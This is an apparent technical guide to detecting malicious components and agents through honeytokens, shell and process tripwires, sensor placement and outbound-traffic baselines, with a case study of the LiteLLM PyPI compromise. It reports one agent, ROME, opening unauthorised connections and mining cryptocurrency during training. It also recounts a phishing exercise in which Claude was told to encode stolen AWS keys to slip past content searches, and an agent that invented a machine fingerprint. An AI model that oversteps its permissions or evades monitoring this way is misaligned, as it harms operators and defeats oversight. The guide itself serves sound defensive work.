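The Low rating makes sense because Google's own libraries get credentials this way. But it is odd to call the request a possible failure to follow best practices when Google also recommends the method for production. The reason may be that the rule searches the agent's logs, where a library's routine request may not appear.

Google gives higher ratings to events with fewer innocent explanations. The rating is High when an agent exports company data to storage outside the organisation. When an agent's account looks up its own permissions, the rating is Low if the account was allowed to do so and High if it wasn't.

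Google's service uses a watcher process to record events while the agent runs, and analyses the processes, scripts and libraries involved. A language-processing model checks Bash and Python scripts for malicious code. The service raises alerts for unexpected shells and known attack tools, among other things. It keeps the data in memory and stores it only if it finds an incident. A separate Google service reads logs, including whatever the agent's programs print, and raises the alert about the metadata server. All these rules were still in preview, meaning Google hadn't fully released them.

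The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so malware that runs as soon as the server launches, as the poisoned LiteLLM release did, could finish before the watcher records anything. The log-based rule may miss a component that prints nothing.

The default rating also affects who reads the alert. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Its monitoring raised an alert but, according to a passage that Cox quotes, didn't rate it as critical or call the engineers on duty. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

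An operator who has checked that an agent never needs cloud credentials should therefore raise this alert's rating. For a single-purpose server, the host can even respond automatically by freezing the server's cgroup. A false alarm then causes only a short interruption.

### Planted credentials

An operator can also plant data that no one has a legitimate reason to access. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a honeytoken as data whose only purpose is to raise an alert when someone accesses it. A common type is a key for an AWS account with no permissions, which the operator leaves in a file where a thief would look. If anyone tries the key, AWS refuses the request and records it, and a monitoring program turns the record into an alert. The guide also suggests planting honeytokens in MCP server entries.

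The alert can trigger when the file is read or when the key is used. An alert on reading comes earlier, but backup software and antivirus scanners open files indiscriminately, and a coding agent may do the same when it searches a folder. An alert on use comes later but has few innocent explanations. An honest agent might still try a key it finds while solving a problem. Even that alert is useful, because seeing what legitimate agents try to use helps operators decide on their permissions, as obormot points out in *Honeypots for AI Agents*.

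Each third-party component's sandbox should contain a different key. If someone uses the key from one MCP server's sandbox, the operator knows which server to investigate. Tracebit, the company Cox works for, automatically issues separate keys to individual containers for this reason.

A decoy key in the wrong place can cause false alarms. AWS's libraries look in the standard environment variables before they try the metadata endpoint. If the operator puts a fake key in those variables, a tool that legitimately uses AWS will pick it up, fail to connect and raise an alert. It is safer to store the key in a separate profile that no legitimate program needs to select.

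As obormot notes, planted credentials detect misbehaviour without preventing it, and only where somebody has planted them. The code in Zenity's cloned skills would probably have collected a decoy, but it would have taken the real keys too. The thief may then wait days before trying any of them, which would delay the alert. If the operator's proxy blocks the upload, nobody outside receives the decoy or triggers the alert, so the operator has to rely on the proxy's log of the refused connection.

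A proxy that decrypts traffic could also search outgoing requests for the decoy. This works against careless theft but is easy to evade. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt included instructions for Claude to encode the AWS credentials before sending them, so a search for the original text would have missed them.

#### How well decoys work

The evidence that decoys work comes mostly from companies that sell or use them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports an attack that exposed secrets in five of its public code repositories. The attacker deleted their copies of the code and the records of their automated jobs to hide the attack. Grafana Labs says it would have taken longer to detect the attack without its planted tokens, but does not estimate how much longer.

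Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a different sort of decoy, a fake network service that offers to help any AI agent that contacts it. Thinkst, which sells decoys, reports that attacking agents based on a range of models contacted the service every time in its own test networks. It doesn't give the number of tests. A good tripwire should also rarely be triggered by harmless agents, but Thinkst doesn't say how often they contacted the service. The result also doesn't apply to ordinary malware in a plugin, which searches fixed locations and doesn't explore a network.

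The service then asks the agents questions, such as which user account they run under. Their answers aren't always reliable. When asked for the fingerprint that identifies its machine, one agent made one up.

Cox names a decoy that Tracebit could have placed at each of 11 steps in the July attack. This is a hypothetical argument rather than a test, and he accepts that, as a vendor, he would be expected to think the attackers could hardly have avoided every decoy. Still, one alert from a key that nobody should use is easier to act on than thousands of weak signals, so the case for decoys is strongest in attacks like this one, where Hugging Face had to pick out the successful path from thousands of failed attempts.

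Cox also quotes advice from OpenAI's talk about the incident, given at the Black Hat security conference. An attacking agent that suspects some credentials are fake has to decide which ones to risk using, and this uncertainty slows it down. This applies to agents that reason about their surroundings, but a fixed script will try a fake key as readily as a real one.

A decoy has to look real to work. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, generate decoys from models of the characters that appear in each credential format. They use these decoys to detect agents that leak credentials after reading hostile text.

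Ordinary text can serve as a decoy too. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The staff added a unique string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Shells in the wrong place

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and attackers often start one because it gives them access to every other program on the machine. Google's service has an "Unexpected Child Shell" rule that raises an alert when a program that doesn't normally start shells starts one. A separate rule detects a reverse shell, which lets an attacker type commands from a remote machine. Two of the malicious skills on ClawHub opened a reverse shell.

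Starting a shell is a good tripwire for a server that tells the time or resizes images. Some legitimate components start a helper program through a shell, so the operator should check for this first. If the component doesn't need a shell, the operator can also leave the shell out of the container and set the alarm to trigger on any attempt to start one.

Coding agents start shells all day, since running commands is how they build and test software. Several other common rules fail for them as well:

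| Event | Image resizer | Tool that reads cloud storage | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the metadata endpoint | Good tripwire | Useless if the tool gets its credentials there | Good only if its tasks don't use the cloud |
| Use of a planted key | Good | Good, if the key is not where the library looks | Good, though the agent may simply be overreaching |
| Start of a shell | Good | Usually good | Useless |
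| Start of a compiler | Good | Good | Useless |
| Deletion of many files | Good | Usually good | Poor, because it deletes old builds |
| Shell controlled from a remote machine | Good | Good | Good |

Operators can still use some of these rules by applying them to individual components rather than the whole agent. If each local MCP server runs in its own cgroup, a program in the kernel can raise an alert when an image-resizing server starts a shell but not when the agent does. This doesn't work for skills, because the agent runs their scripts through its own shell, so a malicious skill's commands look like any others.

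A component that never starts a shell can still be malicious. The credential stealer in Microsoft's agent-framework ran inside Python, which can read files and make network connections without a shell. A shell alert catches attackers who want to give commands, but it may miss malware that already contains all the code it needs.

### Where the sensor sits

Whether a tripwire works also depends on where the operator puts the sensor, the program that records events:

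| Place | What the sensor records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Processes, files and data before encryption | Anything after a component disables or deceives it |
| In the host's kernel, through eBPF | New processes, opened files and connections, including those in containers | The content of encrypted traffic, and most activity inside gVisor or a virtual machine |
| At the proxy | Destinations, and the content of requests if it decrypts them | Files, processes and connections that never reach the proxy |
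| In the cloud provider's logs | Use of cloud credentials, wherever it happens | Which process on the machine was responsible |

A sensor in the kernel usually suits containers best. The component can't easily switch it off, and the sensor can link an event to a process and its cgroup. The sensor relies on containers sharing the host's kernel, so it records little of what happens inside gVisor or a virtual machine.

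Strong network isolation can also keep a tripwire from firing. If a sandbox has no direct route to the network, a request to the metadata endpoint may fail before it reaches the proxy. The credentials are safe, but the proxy doesn't log the attempt. A kernel sensor that monitors the system call for new connections would still record it.

A firewall elsewhere on the company's network can't record the request either, because on Google Cloud the request and the answer never leave the physical machine. The sensor has to be on the machine, or the cloud provider has to supply the data. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes two counters for finding outdated software, one for successful requests without a session token and one for refused requests. On a machine where all the software uses tokens, a refused request can also serve as a tripwire. But the counters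 don't identify the process that made the request, and they don't detect malware that obtains a token first.

### Activity hidden by a virtual machine

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor processes and files for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the EDR software out. From the host, everything inside appeared as a single hypervisor process.

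The EDR software therefore could not have raised an alert if Claude had started an attack tool or opened a planted file inside the virtual machine. As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork in a standard format. Administrators can then study what happened afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If malware sends out a password in the first minute, a log retrieved the next morning helps only with the clean-up. Anthropic advises other developers to plan for this problem early.

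EDR software can presumably watch Cowork's local MCP servers again now that they run outside the virtual machine. An operator who keeps servers in a virtual machine can instead install a sensor inside it that immediately sends each event to the host. Malware that takes over the virtual machine's kernel can silence the sensor, but it can't erase events the host has already received. The host should also raise an alert when the sensor stops reporting.

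Planted keys work even in a virtual machine that nobody can inspect, because the cloud provider sends the alert when someone tries to use one. A company that runs Cowork could put a key in the workspace folder, next to the documents a thief would want.

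## Process counts as a warning sign

A shell alert depends on which program a component starts, but an operator can also count the processes it starts, whatever they are. An image resizer needs one process and perhaps a helper or two, so a hundred processes in its cgroup mean something has gone wrong. In March 2026, an engineer discovered the poisoned LiteLLM release after thousands of processes froze his laptop and he looked for the cause.

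### What to count

"Process count" can refer to any of these quantities:

| Measure | Definition | Rises when | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes alive | Processes that exist in the component's cgroup at one moment | New processes start faster than old ones finish | Short-lived processes that end between two readings |
| Start rate | New processes per minute | The component runs many commands, even one at a time | A single process that does all the work itself |
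| Tree depth | Parent-child links from the component's first process to its most distant descendant | Each process starts another | Chains whose earlier members have already ended |

A script that runs 600 short commands in a minute, one after another, has a start rate of 600 a minute, but never more than two live processes and a depth of 1. A server that starts 50 workers and keeps them has 51 live processes, but its start rate soon falls to zero and its depth is also 1. If each process starts one more and waits for it, ten starts produce a depth of 10. An operator who watches only one of these three numbers would overlook at least one of the components.

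The live count is the easiest to get because the kernel already keeps it for each cgroup, including threads. Measuring the start rate requires a sensor that records every new process, such as an eBPF program.

Process tree depth is the least reliable sign. When a parent process ends, the operating system gives its children a new parent, usually process 1, and the original chain is lost unless the sensor recorded each process's parent when the process started. *Malware Ran on My Mac Today*, by the developer yhc509, describes an infection with the LiteLLM malware through a plugin for Claude Code. More than a thousand Python processes were running, and most had process 1 as their parent. A tool that read the tree then would have found many shallow branches instead of a deep chain.

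### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

Attackers obtained a token for publishing the LiteLLM library after a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner the project used. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives a timeline and the transcript of the investigation. At 10:58 the code editor Cursor started the company's MCP server, which was mostly out of use, on engineer Callum McMahon's laptop. The server's launcher installed 77 packages, including the LiteLLM release published six minutes earlier. The server had no restriction on LiteLLM versions, unlike FutureSearch's main project, which required an older version and stayed safe.

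Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The later attack on Microsoft's agent-framework used the same trick. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, shell history and the `.env` files in which developers keep secrets. It also copied environment variables and queried cloud metadata endpoints. It encrypted the data and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, which doesn't belong to LiteLLM. If it found suitable credentials for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, it tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster.

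The startup file did this work by launching a second Python process, which ran the same startup file and launched a third, and so on. FutureSearch considers this repetition a bug, since it served no purpose for the thieves.

McMahon's Mac had 48 GB of memory, but its processor was at 100%. The process monitor took tens of seconds to open and showed about 11,000 processes. He had raised the process limit to 16,000 for machine-learning work, so the count surprised him less than it might have. As the machine froze, a prompt to give Cursor network access appeared. He photographed the screen and cut the power at 11:09.

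McMahon could tell from the number of processes that something was wrong, but not what. He asked Claude Code to investigate, and its first analysis found no sign of malware. It attributed the processes to a runaway loop, probably in Claude Code itself, which also passes encoded text to Python. A later analysis attributed them to a Cursor update. Claude did not identify the LiteLLM package until 11:40, after a search for the encoded text in the installed tools. McMahon then had it download a fresh copy in a container to confirm that the malware came from PyPI, and he reported it at about noon. When he later reopened Cursor, the malicious package started again.

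Sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because McMahon could still download the malware at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload.

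PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first around the time of McMahon's check. Many of the 119,000 downloads were probably made by automated jobs that nobody was watching. Even so, 13 reports is few for malware that could bring a machine to a halt, which suggests that most people who saw the symptoms didn't connect them with a package.

### What a lower ceiling would have changed

If the process count starts at one and keeps doubling, it reaches 64 after 6 doublings and the 11,000 seen on McMahon's Mac after about 13.4. A limit of 64 processes would therefore have stopped the growth in less than half as many doublings.

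Doubling is a simplification. If each process had started only one other, the count would have grown by one per step. It grew faster because the malware collected credentials with a separate Python program, so each copy launched two Python processes, and both ran the startup file. If the count grew by 60% per step instead of 100%, it would reach 64 after 9 steps and 11,000 after 20, so the ceiling would still take effect early.

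The cgroup limit on processes, `pids.max`, exists only on Linux. To use it, McMahon would have had to run the server in a Linux virtual machine. The alternative was to lower the Mac's own limit on processes per user. Claude suggested a limit of 2,048, which the process count would reach after 11 doublings.

A per-user limit has to be fairly high because it covers everything the user runs. After an unrelated stall the night before, the Mac's report listed 162 processes, so a limit of 64 would have made the computer unusable. Once malware reaches the limit, the user can't start new processes either. On yhc509's Mac, the developer couldn't open a shell to investigate because the system refused to start any more processes. With `pids.max`, only processes in the server's cgroup would have been prevented from starting more.

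Neither limit would have protected the credentials. The first copy of the malware could begin collecting them while the process count was still in single figures. yhc509's machine refused new processes but still contained the empty file that the malware creates when it starts to install itself permanently. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places that step after the upload, so the malware had probably tried to send the data before the machine began refusing new processes.

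A low process limit could have made the attack harder to notice. McMahon says the process storm was the only sign he would have seen. If the MCP server had been limited to 64 processes in a separate virtual machine, his Mac would have kept working, and he might have dismissed the failure of a server he hardly used. A process limit therefore needs an alert when a component reaches it. Linux counts how often this happens for each cgroup in `pids.events`, a file that a monitoring program can check.

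Trend Micro, a security company, also describes production LiteLLM servers with processors at 100% and containers that the kernel killed for lack of memory. Snyk traces the memory exhaustion to the same bug, so these are not independent warnings. If the startup file had launched its data-stealing program only once, none of these warning signs would have appeared.

### The same theft without the bug

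A corrected version would have needed only a few processes: one to run the malware, one to collect the files, and some short commands to read environment variables and query metadata endpoints. An MCP server that starts one or two helper processes looks much the same. The live count and start rate would have barely risen, and the depth would have been two or three.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said at the time that without the error the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer. This is almost certainly true for the two developers, who both say they noticed nothing else. It is less clear how long it would have taken for anyone to notice the malware. Three other releases offer some evidence, although none is a clean comparison.

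The closest comparison is LiteLLM 1.82.7, which carried the same malware without the startup file. The malware ran only when a program used a particular part of the library, so its processes didn't multiply. The attackers uploaded this version 13 minutes before 1.82.8, but FutureSearch didn't add it to its warning until 12:30, about half an hour after publishing the warning about 1.82.8. This fits Karpathy's view, but 1.82.7 also had less chance to attract attention because it was the newest version for only 13 minutes and its malware ran in fewer situations.

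Three days later, the same attackers poisoned Telnyx, a package for telephone services, with malware that ran when a program loaded the package. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 19 minutes for LiteLLM. This suggests that people may find quiet malware nearly as fast, although researchers were already looking for this group's work by then and might have taken much longer a week earlier.

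The third case is the second compromise of LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026. Version 1.107.0 also ran at every Python start, but Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) mentions no flood of processes. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a lock file for the malware's background process. Programs commonly use such a file to stop a second copy from starting, so the attackers presumably avoided the mistake, at least for that process.

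TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, so finding it didn't depend on a frozen laptop. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* claims that the company's scanner flagged the March releases within seconds. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and the warning evidently didn't reach McMahon. The October release also stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half after the companies found it. To avoid installing a malicious release before it is removed, PyPI recommends that operators set the installer to ignore releases less than three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were gone within three hours, well within that waiting period.

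### Signals that would still have fired

The malware's other actions were part of the theft, so they would have happened with or without the bug. Datadog gives their order: the malware collected the secrets, encrypted them, sent them, installed itself permanently, and then checked for further programs to run. An operator can use this order to work out which signals come early enough:

| Signal | When it fires | What the operator needs |
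|---|---|---|
| Read of SSH keys or cloud credentials | Before the data leaves | A file sensor that can link the read to the MCP server |
| Query to a metadata endpoint | Before the data leaves | A sensor for new connections |
| Connection to `models.litellm.cloud` | Before, if a proxy blocks it; during the theft, if a monitor only records it | An allowlist or a network monitor |
| New file that restarts the malware | After | A file sensor |
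| Use of a planted key | After, perhaps by hours | A decoy among the stolen files |

Reading key files is probably the best early warning sign for this server, which had no need for McMahon's SSH keys. The rule has to apply only to the server, because git and other tools on a developer's machine routinely read the same keys. The metadata query would also have been a good warning sign. A laptop has no metadata endpoint to return credentials, but a sensor that watches for new connections could still have recorded the attempt.

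Both events come before the upload, but possibly by only seconds. An alert that reaches a person a minute later would be too late to save the data. To prevent the theft, the operator has to keep the files out of the server's sandbox or connect the alert to an automatic response, such as freezing the cgroup.

The unknown destination is the most dependable of these signals, because the thieves had to send the data somewhere. An allowlist of the addresses the server needed would have blocked the upload and recorded the attempt. A monitor that asks the user to approve connections is weaker, because the address contained LiteLLM's name and someone who knew that the server used LiteLLM might have approved it. The prompt on McMahon's screen showed Cursor's name, which he also had reason to trust. FutureSearch doesn't say whether the malware caused that prompt.

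Network records also help after an incident. Nothing on yhc509's Mac had recorded its connections, so yhc509 could not find out whether the upload had succeeded and had to replace every key and password stored there. FutureSearch faced the same uncertainty about McMahon's credentials, although it says that no user data leaked.

A planted key would have raised an alarm later, because the attackers in October began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after taking the data. That alarm would have come late for the first victim, but still early enough to replace other keys before the attackers tried them.

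### When a process alert goes off

What happened on McMahon's laptop is good evidence that a process count can reveal malware that multiplies, and that one alert can help far more people than the person who sees it. It doesn't show that counting processes detects theft, because the high count came from a programming error, and a harmless loop with the same error would have produced the same count. A normal count is therefore no reason to trust a component.

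The noise did not stop the March theft either. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in that attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The archive doesn't distinguish machines that froze from those that kept running, but the thieves clearly got a lot of data despite the bug.

A process alert is still worth having for a server with one job, because it takes almost no resources and catches broken components as well as badly written malware. Its threshold can be set just above the highest count the server reaches in normal work. Coding agents start many processes during builds and tests, so a fixed threshold for them has to be so high that it mainly protects the machine from overload.

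The operator should allow for the possibility that a theft has already happened. When McMahon cut the power, he interrupted the malware's attempt to install itself, leaving an empty file behind. He also destroyed most of the evidence, so Claude had to reconstruct events from editor logs, a photograph and the package cache. An operator who can freeze the server's cgroup avoids that loss. The operator should then find out which package started the processes before restarting the server, and replace any credentials it could read.

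## Anomaly alerts on outbound calls

A credential stealer can run with only two or three processes, but it still has to send the data out. Operators can look for this with anomaly alerts on outbound calls, which are requests from a component to addresses outside its sandbox. To know which calls are unusual, they need a baseline, a record of the component's past behaviour.

Outbound calls are different from an agent's tool calls. A tool call that reads a local file causes no outbound calls, while one that summarises a website may cause dozens.

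The alerts are most useful where fixed rules can't identify a bad connection. A tool that fetches web pages needs access to almost any address, so neither an allowlist nor a tripwire can do so. An alert could still flag ten thousand uploads from that tool in an hour as unusual.

### Building a baseline

The operator first needs a log of each component's requests, which a proxy can provide. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, describe a test environment with such a log, in which a program intercepts and records the web requests that MCP servers send to outside services. An operator can calculate three baselines from a log like this:

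| Quantity | Baseline | Reason for an alert | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | Calls per minute over past weeks | Far more calls than usual in a minute | A large task, or retries after an error |
| Destinations | Hostnames contacted so far | First contact with a new hostname | A new feature, or a service that changes its address |
| Bytes sent | Data per hour to each destination | Far more data than usual | A user who uploads a large file |

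Each component needs its own baselines, because the agent's traffic would hide a small theft. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At the median step, the agent sent the model provider a conversation of about 119,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte of text. A stolen 40-character key would add less than 0.01% to one such request.

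The usual amount of data also depends on the task. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that image generation ended in a large outbound burst, while plain conversation produced fairly even traffic. A limit based on a week of conversation traffic would raise an alert the first time the agent generated an image.

New destinations are a good signal for a component that always contacts the same few services, but a whole agent routinely does new things. Zhang, Fu and colleagues generated 100 harmless requests for their test environment, and these required 96 different combinations of tools. Their generator picked servers at random and rejected near-duplicates, so real users probably repeat themselves more. Even so, an alert on every new combination would go off constantly.

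AWS CloudTrail Insights, which looks for unusual activity in a customer's cloud account, uses a call-rate baseline. According to AWS, the service counts calls per minute, works out a normal rate each day, and compares current activity with the average of these daily rates over about the previous seven days. In November 2025, AWS (2025) extended the service to data access, so it can detect, for example, a surge in deletions of stored files.

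A new component has no baseline. AWS's *Logging Insights events* says the first alerts can take up to seven days, whereas the poisoned LiteLLM release needed only minutes. If a component steals data from its first day, its baseline will include the theft.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile of past behaviour. By definition, one minute in 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an operator with 1,000 components would get about 1,440 false alarms a day.

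A much rarer threshold is hard to read off the log. A week contains only 10,080 minutes, too few to show what happens once in 100,000. To estimate that, the operator needs a mathematical model of how calls arrive. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that calls arrive independently of one another and that the average rate never changes. If a component averages λ calls a minute, the probability of exactly *k* calls in a given minute is:

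*P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!*

To find the probability of 15 or more calls, the operator adds up *P(15)*, *P(16)* and so on. For a component that averages 4 calls a minute, the model gives these results:

| Alert at | Harmless minutes that trigger it | False alarms across 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| 11 calls | 284 in 100,000 | About 4,090 a day |
| 13 calls | 27 in 100,000 | About 390 a day |
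| 15 calls | 2 in 100,000 | About 29 a day |
| 20 calls | 1 in 100 million | One every 68 days |

The first row follows a common rule of thumb, which is to alert on anything more than three standard deviations above the average. In a Poisson model the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 2, so the rule allows up to 10 calls and produces four false alarms a day for each component. A threshold of 15 reduces this to about one every five weeks.

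Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 appears to remove nearly all the false alarms while still catching large bursts. But this relies on the model's estimate of how often extremely rare minutes occur, which is where a wrong assumption causes the largest errors.

### Bursts and retries

Both Poisson assumptions fail for agents. Suppose a search tool repeatedly sits idle for nine minutes and then makes 40 calls in the tenth. It averages 4 calls a minute, so the Poisson model predicts one false alarm every five weeks. But the tool passes the threshold of 15 calls a minute once every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. A thousand such tools would raise 144,000 false alarms a day, compared with the 29 the model predicts.

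Real sessions alternate between long waits and bursts of tool calls. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, and the agent spent 92% of the total time waiting for its user. A session contained 101 tool calls on average, or about one every five minutes. But while the agent was working, a typical step took around 5 seconds, which allows about 12 calls a minute. Under a Poisson model fitted to the session average, five or more calls would occur in a minute only about once in 380,000 minutes.

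The number of tool calls also varies enormously between sessions. The median session had 25, while the busiest 1% had at least 1,438. Under a Poisson model with the same average, the busiest 1% would start at about 125. The gap is partly due to some sessions being far longer than others, but an operator who sets a limit per session has to account for that too. Zhu and colleagues counted tool calls, many of which never reach the network, so their data show the pattern of agents' activity rather than the rate of outbound calls.

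Retries break the assumption that calls are independent, because one failed call makes another more likely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that one version of the Gemma model attempted 2,757 file edits in a set of coding tasks, and 95.4% of them failed. File edits stay on the machine, but an agent that keeps retrying a broken web service would produce a similarly large number of outbound calls. The agents in the AgentCgroup study also reran the same tests repeatedly.

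Changing the model can shift the baseline. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle a changing workload, the median run took 72 steps with Claude Opus 5 and 320 with GLM-5.3. A threshold tuned for Claude Opus 5 could repeatedly raise false alerts with GLM-5.3.

Better models of this traffic are only starting to appear. *MINT* (2026) says that no model of traffic bursts existed for generative AI applications and introduces one based on measurements. It covers traffic between users and model providers, so an operator can't use it to determine how a particular MCP server behaves.

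Operators therefore have to measure their own components. They can leave out idle minutes so that the baseline describes the component at work, and they can count calls per user request as well as per minute. They should start a new baseline after a change of model or a major update.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious activity is rare. Suppose an organisation's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and a malicious component is active in one of them. The detector catches 95% of malicious sessions. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions on which it raises an alert, is 2%. On an average day, it produces:

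- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

That is about 210 false alarms for each true one, so any given alert has less than a 0.5% chance of being real. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious sessions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

*chance that an alert is real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

When malicious sessions are rare, most alerts from a detector that is "95% accurate" can be false. Many people overlook this, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to a hypothetical small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only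 about 2% would be real.

For an alert to have even odds of being real, the detector can raise only 0.95 false alarms a day across the 10,000 sessions, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, roughly 200 times lower than 2%. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every malicious session would raise 200 false alarms for each true one at a 2% false-positive rate.

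The false-positive rate also has to use the same unit as the rest of the calculation. The Poisson threshold of 15 calls has a false-positive rate of only 0.002% per minute, but the chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour session (480 minutes) is about 1%. Even with perfectly Poisson traffic, the threshold would be 100 times too loose to give even odds that an alert is real.

Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms operators will tolerate, but he cites research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggests most operators would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false.

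### How accurate current detectors are

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' network traffic and tested 13 existing methods for classifying encrypted traffic. The methods used features such as the size, timing and direction of packets, without reading their content. In the malicious recordings, agents attacked a website, wrote harmful code or tried to escape a sandbox.

The best-documented result came from Deep Fingerprinting, a method originally developed to recognise which website someone is visiting. It detected 17 of the 20 malicious recordings in the test set and raised false alarms on two of the 189 harmless ones, a rate of 1.1%. In an organisation with 10,000 sessions a day, one of them malicious, those rates would produce about 106 false alarms a day, or about 125 for each true alarm.

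All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the recordings correctly, but a program that labeled every recording harmless would score 90.4%. One method had exactly this score and found only three of the malicious recordings.

At least five methods raised no false alarms, but they found just 20% to 30% of the malicious recordings. Four of these five caught nearly all the website attacks and none of the other misuse. Attacking a website involves scanning and unusual requests, which change the pattern of traffic, but an agent that writes malware produces almost the same traffic as one that writes ordinary software.

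A test with 189 harmless recordings also can't establish a very low false-positive rate. With no false alarms in 189 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.6%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 harmless recordings without a false alarm. The methods classified complete recordings, so the results don't show whether the methods could raise an alert in time to prevent a theft.

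Requiring two signals before raising an alert can reduce false alarms. If each signal has a false-positive rate of 2% and they are independent, both occur in only 0.04% of harmless sessions. That leaves four false alarms a day in the example, while the two together still catch 90% of malicious sessions. But the signals are often not independent, because one unusual but harmless task can cause several.

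### ROME: alerts from a training cluster

Alerts on outbound traffic work better when normal traffic falls within a narrow range. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Researchers were training ROME, a language model for agents, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

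The team first assumed the cause was a break-in or a wrong network setting. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records, the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although neither was part of any task. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model.

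The firewall could detect the mining traffic without any information about the agent's intentions, and a training server has little innocent reason to send such traffic. But the alerts didn't identify the cause, so the team needed a second set of records with matching times to find it. Operators should therefore synchronise the clocks used for the proxy and agent logs, and identify each session in both.

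Logs of tool calls alone might have missed the connection. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that checking the destinations a tool records can't catch a connection the agent opens inside a shell command. The tool's record would show only that the agent ran a command.

The case provides less support for statistical thresholds. The firewall reported policy violations, which suggests that it applied fixed rules rather than looking for unusual traffic. The researchers also don't say how many alerts they received or how long the mining had been going on, so we can't tell how quickly the firewall detected it.

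### Elastic: a sequence of weak signals

On a developer's laptop, few events stand out so clearly. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, describes four days of alerts from a Mac on which a developer used Claude Code:

| Date in July 2026 | What the monitoring software recorded |
|---|---|
| 20 | Malware warnings about VPN and tunnel programs |
| 21 | A script that queried an outside analytics service, and a change to Claude's memory file |
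| 22 | A surge in processes started by AI tools |
| 23 | Password logins at temporary public addresses, more tunnel programs, and settings to keep a tunnel running after a restart |

A tunnel program gives a service on the laptop a public web address without changing the firewall. Developers use them to show unfinished work to colleagues, but attackers also use them to get back into a machine. The other events are just as ambiguous. Commercial VPN software often triggers malware warnings, and the rule behind the surge on 22 July goes off even when a coding agent runs the harmless command `git status`.

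The alerts were far more informative together. Someone had published a private application from the laptop, logged in through the public address, and configured the tunnel to survive a restart. No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic's analysts reconstructed it after following two leads to the same machine, one from a web domain's reputation and the other from several alerts that occurred together.

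Even the full sequence didn't show whether there had been an attack, and Elastic leaves the question open. A script retried the login page until it responded, then signed in and fetched advertising spending figures. Malware often contacts its controller in a similar loop, but a developer testing their own dashboard would write much the same script.

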